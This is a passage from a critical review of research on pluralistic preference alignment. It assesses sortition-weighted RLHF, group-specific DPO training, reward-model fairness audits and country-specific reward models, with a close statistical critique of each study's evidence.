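| US subset | 9,541 | 230 | every pair equally | about 12 |

The US subset consists of 230 Americans whom Kirk and colleagues matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Every trained model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes over the full dataset. The panel and US-subset runs repeated the same pairs many times to reach that number. The values in the last column come from simple division.

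### The public constitution and the automated judge

The test used a list of 75 principles for AI behavior. According to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), the company asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, to help pick rules for a chatbot. On the online platform Polis, they could vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, and Anthropic condensed the results into the 75 principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic collected these votes separately from PRISM's ratings, so the test doesn't just measure whether a model has memorized the ratings it was trained on.

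Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. Each of the five models answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers from best to worst for that clause. It ranked them five times per question, randomly shuffling the answers each time, which produced 15,000 rankings for each model size. The repeated rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.78. The order of presentation mattered little, as answers in each position ranked first 18% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

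They used the Borda count, among other methods, to turn rankings into scores. In a ranking of five answers, the best earns 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0 for the worst. A model's Borda score is its average number of points, which is also the average number of rivals it beats. The five scores always average 2, so one model's score can rise only if another's falls.

### Results at three model sizes

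At 8B, the judge preferred the weighted model to the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 50.6 to 53.4%. The panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% and the US-subset model in 57.6%. The models ranked in the same order at every size: panel first, then US subset, weighted, unweighted and untrained.

| Borda gap | 1B | 3B | 8B | 8B, updates matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
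| Weighted over unweighted | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| Panel over unweighted | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.497 |
| Panel over US subset | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.341 | 0.315 |
| US subset over unweighted | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.188 | 0.182 |

Borda gaps are harder to interpret than win rates because they depend on which other models were compared. The weighted model's 52% win rate against the unweighted model contributes 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 to the gap between them. The remaining 0.036 comes from the weighted model doing slightly better against the three other models.

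The results only partly support Sana and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of representative panels grows with model size. The gaps between the weighted and unweighted models and between the panel and the US subset grow. But the panel's lead over the unweighted model, the most direct comparison of a representative group with the raw pool, was larger at 3B than at 8B, and the US subset's lead shrank. The smallest increase, from 0.038 to 0.045, is well within measurement error. The results also cover only three sizes, and the 8B model comes from an older Llama release than the other two.

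Six methods of combining the rankings, including Bradley–Terry, put the panel model first, so the result isn't an artifact of the Borda count. The six results aren't independent, though, because all the methods summarize the same judgments of the same answers.

### A small panel that beat the whole pool

Reweighting the whole pool toward American demographics gained 2 points over an even split, while training on one panel drawn to the same quotas gained almost 12. This gap is puzzling given the equality between weighting and panels. The representation of Americans is unlikely to explain the other 10 points, because the weighting targeted the same population.

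Repetition is one possible explanation. The panel model saw each of its pairs about ten times as often as the unweighted model saw its own, which may have taught it more thoroughly to write the kind of answer people like. The results for the small models fit this explanation. At 1B, after two passes over all 57,750 pairs, the unweighted model scored only 0.06 Borda points above the untrained one, and the weighted model only 0.10 above it. The panel model scored 0.55 above it. Two passes seem to have taught the 1B model very little, with or without weighting.

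Sana and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They measured how far training had moved the 8B model's parameters and found that the panel and US-subset runs had moved them by 0.275% and 0.291% of their overall size, against 0.240% for the unweighted run. They then retrained the panel model for 2,200 updates and the US-subset model for 2,100, which brought all the distances to about 0.24%. The order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, as the last column of the table shows. So at 8B, the panel model's lead doesn't come from its parameters having moved further. But even the shortened run used each panel pair about 12 times, and two models' parameters can move the same distance in different directions.

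The check also hints at how precise the small gap is. Sana and colleagues retrained only the panel and US-subset models, yet the Borda gap between the weighted and unweighted models fell from 0.076 to 0.066 when the judge compared them with the retrained models.

A better control would be to draw 145 people at random, ignoring demographics, and train on their pairs for the same number of updates. If the random panel also beat the full pool by 12 points, the gain would come from training repeatedly on a small set of pairs. If it did no better than the full pool, the gain would come from the quotas. Sana and colleagues trained no such model, which is the most serious gap in the experiment.

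Sana and colleagues also trained on only one panel, so its 145 members may have been good annotators by chance. If annotators split evenly over two answers, the standard error of a vote by a panel that size is about 4 percentage points. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which simulates juries of personalized reward models on PRISM data, found in a preliminary analysis that jury composition can substantially affect outcomes, particularly when jurors' preferences differ. The LEXIMIN lottery contains many other valid panels, so they could have drawn ten and reported the spread of results. The matching order at 1B, 3B and 8B doesn't rule out a lucky panel, because such a panel would help at every model size.

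### Americans in the minority

Of the 145 panel members, 56 took part from the United States, 27 from the United Kingdom, and 62 from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues set no quota on country, which enlarged the pool and made the other quotas easier to meet. They call this a practical compromise. The panel resembles American adults in its proportions of traits such as age and religion, but 61% of its members live in other countries. A Black participant in South Africa, for example, could count toward the quota for Black Americans.

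*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that sortition research has not settled what share of a panel a group without quotas should get. Here, the split between Americans and foreigners depended on which participants happened to have the scarce attributes. Americans wrote the constitution used as the yardstick, so country seems at least as relevant as the seven attributes. If the constitution measured distinctively American values, the US subset should have had an advantage, but the panel, which had a foreign majority, beat it in 57.6% of comparisons.

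One of two reasons Sana and colleagues suggest for the panel's lead over the US subset is that LEXIMIN avoids giving anyone in a rare combination of groups a near-zero chance of selection, so the panel may include viewpoints that a fixed subset misses. But quotas on single attributes don't guarantee fair shares for combinations. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel that has proportional numbers of women and of young people but not of young women. When Flanigan and colleagues checked such combinations in one real pool, LEXIMIN represented them about as accurately as the older algorithm did.

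The other suggested reason is that LEXIMIN gives demographically identical people equal chances of selection, which should reduce the influence of any one annotator's idiosyncrasies. This is true only before the panel is drawn. Afterwards, the selected annotators' idiosyncrasies count in full, and people with the same demographics who were not selected have no influence. Equal chances would dilute individual idiosyncrasies in the weighted model, but that model did worse.

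The panel also had fewer people than the US subset, used each pair more often, met quotas on seven attributes instead of three, and weighted each person equally regardless of how many pairs they had supplied. Sana and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work.

### Two changes in the weighted model

The comparison between the weighted and unweighted models avoids most of these problems, since both used the same pairs the same number of times. But the weighted loss both applies the inclusion probabilities and removes the extra influence that unweighted pooling gives to people who supplied more pairs, and the second change alone could shift the model.

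Either change could account for a 2-point gain. The demographic weights may have helped, or people who talk to a chatbot for ten turns may rate answers differently, and giving their ratings less weight may have helped. The two changes could also have had opposite effects. A sixth model, trained on all 57,750 pairs with each person counted equally and no demographic weights, would have separated the two effects, but it would have required one more run per size.

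The effect of the weights may look too small because of how the loss was normalized. Sana and colleagues trained on a single GPU and built up each update from smaller batches. Normalizing within small batches partly cancels the weights, and summing the weights across devices doesn't fix this when there is only one GPU. If they normalized within the smaller batches, the weighted model was closer to the unweighted one than the formula implies, and an implementation that avoids this might produce a larger difference.

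### Intervals around a single training run

The weighted model's win rate has an interval of 50.6 to 53.4%, which excludes 50% and would usually count as a significant result. But Sana and colleagues computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the judge's verdicts on the same two trained models. It therefore reflects how the judge would compare those two models on more questions of the same kind, and doesn't account for variation between training runs. Sana and colleagues report no repeated seeds, and establishing a 2-point edge would take many training runs.

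The intervals for the Borda scores are too narrow even as a measure of uncertainty in the evaluation. They come from resampling the 15,000 rankings as if they were independent, but the five rankings of each question come from the same judge reading the same five answers and mostly agree. The 40 questions about each clause also overlap in subject.

The weighted model beat the unweighted model at all three model sizes, each of which used a separate pair of training runs. If weighting made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that the result is repeatable. The panel's lead over the unweighted model was around 0.5 Borda points at all three sizes, which seems unlikely to come from differences in random seeds alone.

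Answer length may also explain part of the weighted model's small edge. Sana and colleagues found that the longer of two answers won 53.7% of comparisons, which they call a mild preference. If only length mattered, the weighted model would need to give the longer answer in about 77% of comparisons to win 52% of them. That is a lot for two models with such similar training, so length probably doesn't explain the whole edge. Length alone can't explain the panel's 61.8%, since always giving the longer answer would win only 53.7% of comparisons.

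### A yardstick built from agreement

The constitution is poorly suited to detecting differences between groups. Anthropic found a high degree of consensus on most statements, although the platform also identified two opinion groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which trained a model on these principles, describes the public's version as more focused on objectivity and accessibility than the company's own. Reweighting can therefore reverse few preferences, because hardly anyone of any age or religion wants an AI to be biased or hard to understand. A model that does better on such clauses may simply write clearer and more balanced answers.

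The starting models make this more likely. A language model that has only learned to predict text often rambles or fails to answer, and preference training on almost anyone's ratings teaches it to respond properly. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that such models are less fluent in conversation and advise reading the results as relative changes. But relative changes can also reflect fluency, which the judge's rankings don't separate from values. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers, with no human ratings to check it against. Its consistent rankings show that it applied some standard reliably, but that may not be the standard of the Americans who wrote the clauses.

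Sana and colleagues could directly test whether demographics affect scores on the American constitution by training a model in the same way on a panel matched to a different country. If that model scored equally well, the scores would reflect something other than resemblance to Americans. The researchers could also separately score the clauses on which the two groups' opinions differed.

### Which conclusions hold up

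The proof that weighting by inclusion probability equals the average panel is sound and useful, because it lets a developer apply quotas without discarding data. The judge also clearly preferred the panel models to the unweighted ones among the models that Sana and colleagues trained, and this preference held in the matched-update check at 8B. Selecting 145 people and training on them repeatedly changed the models far more than reweighting all 1,394 did. Without a random panel for comparison, we don't know whether the quotas contributed to that difference.

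The claim that representative weights improve a model rests on the comparison of the weighted and unweighted models, and this evidence is weak. The weighted model scored 2 points higher in single runs, the comparison changed two things at once, and the test mostly measures things people agree about. The result is consistent with demographic weighting having a small effect or none.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the expanded version of the paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, adds more weighting functions, more panel sizes and a second preference dataset. It is more cautious, describing the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The panel was still strongest on PRISM, but weighting the whole pool was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding a lot of higher-quality data. The quality of the pairs can therefore matter as much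 as the demographics of the people who judged them, and selecting a panel by quota changes both.

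## Training on the ratings of one social group at a time

Sana and colleagues shifted annotators' weights by degrees, and the trained models barely changed. A more extreme experiment trains each model on one group's ratings alone. If women and men want different things from a language model, models trained only on women's or only on men's ratings should show the difference more clearly than models trained on a reweighted mixture. Ali, Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison for gender, politics and ethnicity in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025; presented at AAAI 2026).

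### The same responses for every group

They recruited 1,095 people on Prolific: 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and a few who did not give a country. Each person read five items, each consisting of a prompt and one response, and rated every item on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness (whether the response recognizes the user's feelings), sensitivity, stereotypical gender bias and helpfulness. Ratings used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 per quality, across 1,761 items with about three raters each.

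All the prompts were about gender, and many came from collections of deliberately provocative questions. The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. German raters read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

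Unlike in PRISM, every group rated items from the same pool, so differences in subject matter can't be mistaken for differences in taste. The responses also varied more than PRISM's, from kind to vicious. Social groups should be especially likely to disagree about such responses, so any effects are probably larger than ordinary chatbot conversations would produce.

### Differences between groups and within them

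Ali and colleagues compared groups with an ordinal regression, which estimates how a trait such as gender changes the odds of a higher rating while other traits stay fixed. A man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times a woman's. They report this as men finding the responses 18% less toxic, but the 18% describes odds. If 40% of women agree that a response is toxic, the ratio implies that about 35% of men do. For emotional awareness, the odds ratio was 1.27 for conservatives relative to liberals and 1.44 for Black participants relative to White ones. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that figure belongs to sensitivity.)

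Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities. Seven of the regression's 70 coefficients were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four. Four of the seven had p-values of 0.001 or less, so it is unlikely that all seven arose by chance.

The shifts are small compared with the differences between individuals. The regression implies that if a random man and a random woman rate the same response, she leans toward the more toxic judgment about 53% of the time and he does about 47% of the time. The rater's gender alone would therefore predict little about the rating.

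Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if ratings were paired at random across all items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. A value of 0.38 means that two women rating the same response disagree 62% as much as they would if they had rated different responses, so women's average rating only loosely represents what individual women want.

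The value for Black participants is also imprecise. These 138 participants gave 690 toxicity ratings, and if those were spread at random over the 1,761 items, only about a hundred items had ratings from two Black participants to compare.

### From single ratings to preference pairs

DPO trains on preference pairs, but these participants rated responses one at a time. Ali and colleagues made pairs by treating the response rated higher on a given quality as accepted and the lower-rated one as rejected. They must have done the reverse for toxicity, since training made the models less toxic.

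A participant who saw five of the 1,761 items would rarely have rated two responses to the same prompt. Most pairs must therefore combine ratings from different people, so they partly reflect differences in how strict the raters were. In PRISM, by contrast, the same person rated both answers in a pair.

The conversion also discards the kind of difference that the regression found, because DPO uses only the order within a pair. If women judged every response one step more toxic than men did, the two groups would produce identical pairs and models. The group matters only if its members order the responses differently or separate them more clearly. The regression doesn't test for either, because it estimates a single shift for all responses. It would have helped to know whether conservatives, for example, were especially kind in rating the "Republican voter" responses.

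### Models trained on one group

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. The smaller group's ratings therefore limited the training data to at most 690 ratings each for Black and White participants, and at most about 1,040 each for conservatives and liberals. They repeated everything on seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions with reduced safety restrictions. They trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

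GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' responses. It gave toxicity a score anywhere from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. Across the seven base models:

- models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's (p = 0.002);
- models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' (p = 0.010);
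- models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' (p = 0.001).

In the introduction, these figures appear as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points. For emotional awareness, this means the judge considered about five more responses in every hundred emotionally aware. For toxicity, it means a slightly lower average score, not that a share of responses changed from toxic to harmless.

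Each effect appeared only in the quality that was rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and the models trained on liberals' or White participants' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity from their counterparts.

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gender gap. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, less than twice the political gap of 0.049. Relative to the overall effect of training, the choice of raters mattered a good deal for emotional awareness and not much for toxicity.

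Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. Black and conservative participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that people who find most responses emotionally aware distinguish less sharply between good and bad ones, so the model learns less from their ratings. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of White and liberal raters. Asking Black participants to compare the two finished models would have helped to decide between these explanations, but no participant rated the trained models' output. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time, but 50 responses are too few to detect a bias of a few points toward one group's standard.

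### What the intervals cover

The published p-values come from a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers use to combine several trials. If base model $i$ shows an effect $\theta_i$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i v_i \theta_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty of the measurement on that base model and $\tau^2$ is the variation in the true effect from one base model to another. Ali and colleagues show 95% intervals only as error bars. Working back from the p-values with a normal approximation gives roughly 0.01 to 0.09 for the liberal–conservative gap, 0.02 to 0.07 for the White–Black gap and 0.01 to 0.06 for the gender gap. All three exclude zero, but the lower ends are close to it.

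They report no repeated seeds. Each base model has one training run per group, so its result includes training noise, which $\tau^2$ combines with real differences between base models. The intervals therefore account for seed variation indirectly, but how much of the spread it causes is unknown. Results from several base models are still better evidence than a single pair of runs, because chance effects of the seed are unlikely to go in the same direction on all of them.

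The intervals don't account for which people were sampled. All seven base models were trained on the same ratings, so if the 138 Black participants or the White participants selected to match them happened to be unusual, the same quirk would appear in all seven models and look like a consistent result. The natural control is to split the participants at random into two groups of the same size, train a model on each, and measure how much the two models differ. Without it, the gap between liberals and conservatives could partly reflect differences that would appear between any two groups of about 200 people.

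Ali and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ratings had nothing to do with general knowledge, so the results give a rough idea of incidental variation. The two models in a group comparison differed by 1.3 points on average and by as much as 2.9. Averaged over the seven base models, the differences nearly cancelled out. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.8 points higher than those trained on men's, while White participants' models scored 0.2 lower than Black participants' and liberals' 0.1 lower than conservatives'. Individual models therefore differ by a point or two for no evident reason. The gaps in toxicity and emotional awareness remain after averaging, although they come from a different kind of score.

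### Keeping disagreement or taking a vote

Raters disagreed on 85% of the items, so the researchers also had to decide how to combine the ratings. Majority vote, the usual method, is itself a weighting scheme because it gives zero weight to raters who lose the vote on an item. Ali and colleagues compared it with four alternatives, using all raters' toxicity ratings and the same seven base models. The label counts below follow from their description of each rule.

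| Rule | Labels left for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority vote weakens alignment by suppressing minority perspectives.

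The table supports a more modest conclusion. Keeping every rating leaves three times as many labels as majority vote and about twenty times as many as unanimity. More labels usually mean more training steps, so some of the advantage may come from the amount of data. Averaging is the better comparison because it leaves as many labels as majority vote, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, because it replaces three opinions with one number that a minority view shifts only slightly.

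Majority vote seems to have done badly because there was often no majority. With three raters and five categories, ratings of 1, 3 and 4 are a tie, and breaking it at random is the same as picking one rater at random. This would explain why majority vote did only slightly better than keeping the first rater's rating. The average of 1, 3 and 4 rounds to 3, which is a steadier estimate of how toxic people find the response. The experiment is good evidence against taking votes among three people on a fine scale. It doesn't show whether minority raters contributed anything distinctive, and testing that would require removing their ratings while keeping the number of labels constant.

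The comparison of rating scales has a similar complication, because people gave only five-point ratings. Ali and colleagues merged these into three categories, and then into two by dropping the neutral ones. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the binary one. But merging "agree" and "strongly agree" turns a usable preference into a tie, and dropping neutral ratings discards data, so the coarser scales probably gave DPO less to learn from. People might also answer differently if they saw only two options. The reported p-values for the five-point scale's lead are 0.0141 over the binary scale and 0.0140 over the three-point one. These are nearly identical even though the gaps are 0.044 and 0.017, so one of the p-values may be a misprint.

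### Percentages that measure different things

Side by side, "53%" and "22%" for technical choices make "3.4 to 5.0 percentage points" for social groups look trivial. The figures have different denominators. The 53% is a ratio of two reductions, 0.242 divided by 0.158, while the 3.4 points is a plain difference between two scores. On the common scale of the judge's scores, the comparison looks like this:

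| Comparison | Quality scored | Gap between the models | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | toxicity | 0.035 | 3.4 points |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | emotional awareness | 0.049 | 5.0 points |
| White or Black participants' ratings | emotional awareness | 0.046 | 4.7 points |
| Five-point or binary scale | toxicity | 0.044 | 22% |
| All ratings or majority vote | toxicity | 0.084 | 53% |

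Choosing between women's and men's ratings affected toxicity nearly as much as choosing between five-point and binary scales, and a bit less than half as much as replacing majority vote. The gender gap would look much bigger as a ratio. If the model trained on men's ratings had lowered toxicity by 0.158, as the majority-vote model did, the model trained on women's ratings would have lowered it by 0.193, or 22% more.

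The emotional-awareness rows can't be ranked against the toxicity rows, because a 0.05 difference in the share of responses that pass a yes-or-no test isn't the same quantity as a 0.05 difference in an average on a sliding scale. The survey's 18% figure for men and women is a third kind of quantity, a comparison of odds among raters before any training.

All the group gaps also come from moving 100% of the weight from one group to another. If the effect on toxicity were proportional to the weight moved, shifting 20 percentage points from men to women would change the score by 0.007. Experiments that mix groups in measured proportions can test whether effects are proportional.

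### Earlier classifiers for content moderation

Researchers used this design on classifiers that help moderate online comments before they applied it to language models. For *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) paid 1,000 people to compare pairs of comments that differed only in the social group they mentioned. One comment might insult Catholics and the other women, and the annotator decided whether deleting only one would be unfair. Each person judged 20 pairs from a set of 1,500 that the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

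The researchers then trained classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels of one group at a time. They added older data because the contentious pairs alone were too hard to learn from. The older data mostly recorded what annotators thought the average American would say, so the classifiers learned each group's picture of national opinion rather than its own views. The researchers scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "unfair" and "not unfair" cases, so guessing scores 50%.

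A classifier trained on one group's ratings generally did not predict that group's labels best, which it should have done if people in the group shared a distinctive standard. On women's labels, the classifier trained on men scored 62.7% and the one trained on women 62.0%. On non-White annotators' labels, the classifier trained on White annotators scored 58.4% and the one trained on non-White annotators 55.6%. Classifiers trained on Democrats and on Republicans were within a point of each other on every test set. Some groups' labels were easier to predict than others', regardless of which group supplied the training data. Unlike Ali and colleagues, Lerner and colleagues did not equalize the amount of data across groups, which may explain part of these results.

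Their uncertainty estimates are better for judging noise because they repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The 95% intervals extend one to two points on either side for most groups, which is wider than the gap between the classifiers trained on men and on women. On a test set of everyone's labels, they found statistically significant differences between the models by gender, race and age, so the training group changed the classifiers but did not make them work better for that group.

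Lerner and colleagues also gave every group equal weight by letting the group classifiers vote, and compared the result with one classifier trained on all the labels. The vote scored significantly higher for 8 of 9 broad groups and for 9 of 24 combinations such as older White Democratic women. But combining classifiers tends to raise accuracy regardless of their training data, and the pattern of gains suggests that this explains much of the improvement. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points for White annotators and 4.0 for non-White ones, and it did not rise for people under 38. A vote among classifiers trained on random subsets would have shown how much equal weighting added. Lerner and colleagues also found, as Ali and colleagues did, that training on every individual label worked better than training on majority votes.

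### An audit of finished reward models

Developers who use an existing reward model can't reweight its annotators, but they can measure whose preferences it fits. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this for nine publicly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They used PRISM to calculate each model's pair accuracy for every group within nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. For each attribute, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

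The gaps ran from 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender, from 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity, from 2.7 to 8.1 for location and from 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. The ranking of attributes by gap size is partly an artifact, because the difference between the highest and lowest values tends to be larger when there are more groups or smaller ones, and religion includes tiny groups such as Sikhs and followers of folk religions. A religion gap of 10.1 points in one model was not statistically significant, nor was an education gap of 5.7 points in another (p = 0.77). The significant results also need some caution, because a chi-squared test treats response pairs as independent, although each participant supplied many. Ethnicity and location show the most consistent evidence of real differences, with significant gaps in all nine models for ethnicity and in eight for location.

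Li and colleagues then retrained two of the reward models with a method they call FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling). They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the role of a member of each group and looked for answers to the same question that received very different rewards. FaRM adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1) - r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta^{(0)}\rVert^2,$$

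where $a^1$ and $a^2$ are answers written for two groups, $\theta^{(0)}$ is the original set of parameters and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model holds on to them. The first term pulls the two rewards together. No human preferences enter this stage, and no annotator's weight changes.

| | Gemma, 2B | | Llama 3.2, 3B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before | After | Before | After |
| Average gap in agreement between groups (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
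| Mean squared difference in reward | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Score on chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Score on hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Score on safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Score on reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The average gap between groups shrank by about 2.4 points in both models, but scores on the general tests of reward quality fell by 3 to 11 points. Li and colleagues describe this drop as a compromise of 8%. The drop is large relative to the narrowing of the gaps, particularly for the Llama model, which lost 11 points on the hard chat questions.

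The method may also narrow gaps between groups by serving some of them worse. In the extreme case, a reward model that gave every response the same score would make the first term zero and serve all groups equally badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this case and report that agreement rose for some poorly matched groups and fell slightly for some well-matched ones. They also tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new questions.

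## Reward models trained on one country's preferences

Li and colleagues found that most public reward models fit participants from some places better than others. A developer can try to improve the fit for a particular place by training such a model further on preference pairs from people there. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues did this with PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They excluded the United States and Britain, whose participants they take to represent majority opinion, and countries with too few respondents.

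By Kirk and colleagues' count, each of the seven countries has between 54 and 86 participants. Oh and colleagues kept 15% of each country's participants, roughly 8 to 13 people, for testing. They used the other participants' pairs to further train two existing reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and one with 8 billion parameters from the Tülu 3 project. They also kept a frozen copy of each, the general model, and compared every local choice with its scores.

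### Filtering and weighting by disagreement

Suppose an annotator preferred response $y^+$ to response $y^-$. Under Bradley–Terry, the general model's scores imply a probability for that choice:

$$p = \sigma\big(r_{\text{gen}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{gen}}(x,y^-)\big).$$

If $p$ is above one half, the general model ranks the two responses as the annotator did. The method then takes two steps.

1. Filter: keep the pair only if $p < \tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, this drops every pair on which the annotator and the general model agree, on the ground that such pairs teach the model little about the country.
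2. Weight: multiply the training loss on each remaining pair by

$$W = \min\left(e^{\left(r_{\text{gen}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{gen}}(x,y^-)\right)/\beta},\ 1\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how fast the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With $\beta = 1$ and $p$ below one half, $W$ is the odds $p/(1-p)$.

One of the pairs came from a South African participant who asked how many countries use the death penalty. One answer gave the figure 53 and cited Amnesty. The other began with a caveat that a precise number is hard to provide. The participant rated them 85 and 30, but the general model scored them −0.06 and 1.02. The gap of −1.08 gives $p = \sigma(-1.08) = 0.25$, so the pair passes the filter. Its weight is $e^{-1.08} = 0.34$, about a third of its weight in ordinary training.

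| General model's probability for the annotator's choice | Ordinary training | Weight with $\tau = 0.5$ | Weight with $\tau = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | dropped | dropped |
| 0.60 | 1 | dropped | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weights reverse the usual emphasis of the loss. The slope of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so ordinary training pulls hardest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Training starts from the general model, so the initial pull on the death-penalty pair is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which the weight reduces to 0.34 × 0.75, or about 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the initial weighted pull equals $p$ on every pair where the general model disagrees with the label, so the pairs with the strongest disagreement change the model least.

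Oh and colleagues interpret a small disagreement with the general model as a subtle cultural difference. It may also reflect a random choice, since under Bradley–Terry, as they note, choices between nearly equal responses are noisy. If an annotator picks at random between two such responses, about half of the picks go against the general model. The filter keeps exactly those picks, and the weight counts them almost in full. The formula also ignores how far apart the annotator's own ratings were. A Chilean participant rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, and that pair gets a weight of 0.50, while the South African's 55-point preference gets 0.34.

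When the general model strongly disagrees with an annotator, the model may be wrong. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese and preferred a reply that encouraged them. The rejected reply began "I am 58", as if the model were the one asking. The general model scored the rejected reply 4.75 and the preferred one −1.5, so the weight on this pair is 0.002.

Both formulas weight pairs without reference to the annotator, so a person's influence is the sum of their pairs' weights. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, an annotator who disagrees mildly ($p = 0.4$) on 20 pairs has a total weight of 13.3. One who disagrees strongly ($p = 0.1$) on the same number has 2.2, and one who always agrees has none. Two Chileans can therefore differ sixfold in influence because one disagrees more strongly with a reward model that neither helped to train.

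That reward model has its own biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models consistently favored some groups over others, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across groups and models on one set of survey questions. Disagreeing with a general model therefore doesn't necessarily mean being far from world opinion. Oh et al. say they don't assume the general model is correct, but their weights still depend on it.

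### Accuracy in seven countries

The OpenAssistant model's pair accuracy averaged 58.55% before any country training, 62.12% after ordinary training on all of a country's pairs, and 63.42% with the tuned version of the new method. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training on local pairs, and the filter and weights added 1.3 points.

| Country | Test pairs | General model | Ordinary training | Tuned method | Gain over ordinary |
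|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | 54.54 | 60.03 ± 0.14 | 59.89 ± 0.66 | −0.14 |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.06 | 61.80 ± 0.31 | 64.17 ± 0.41 | 2.37 |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.55 | 62.58 ± 1.37 | 62.30 ± 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Australia | 411 | 59.61 | 59.93 ± 0.80 | 60.26 ± 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Mexico | 122 | 51.64 | 60.93 ± 1.52 | 63.39 ± 1.25 | 2.46 |
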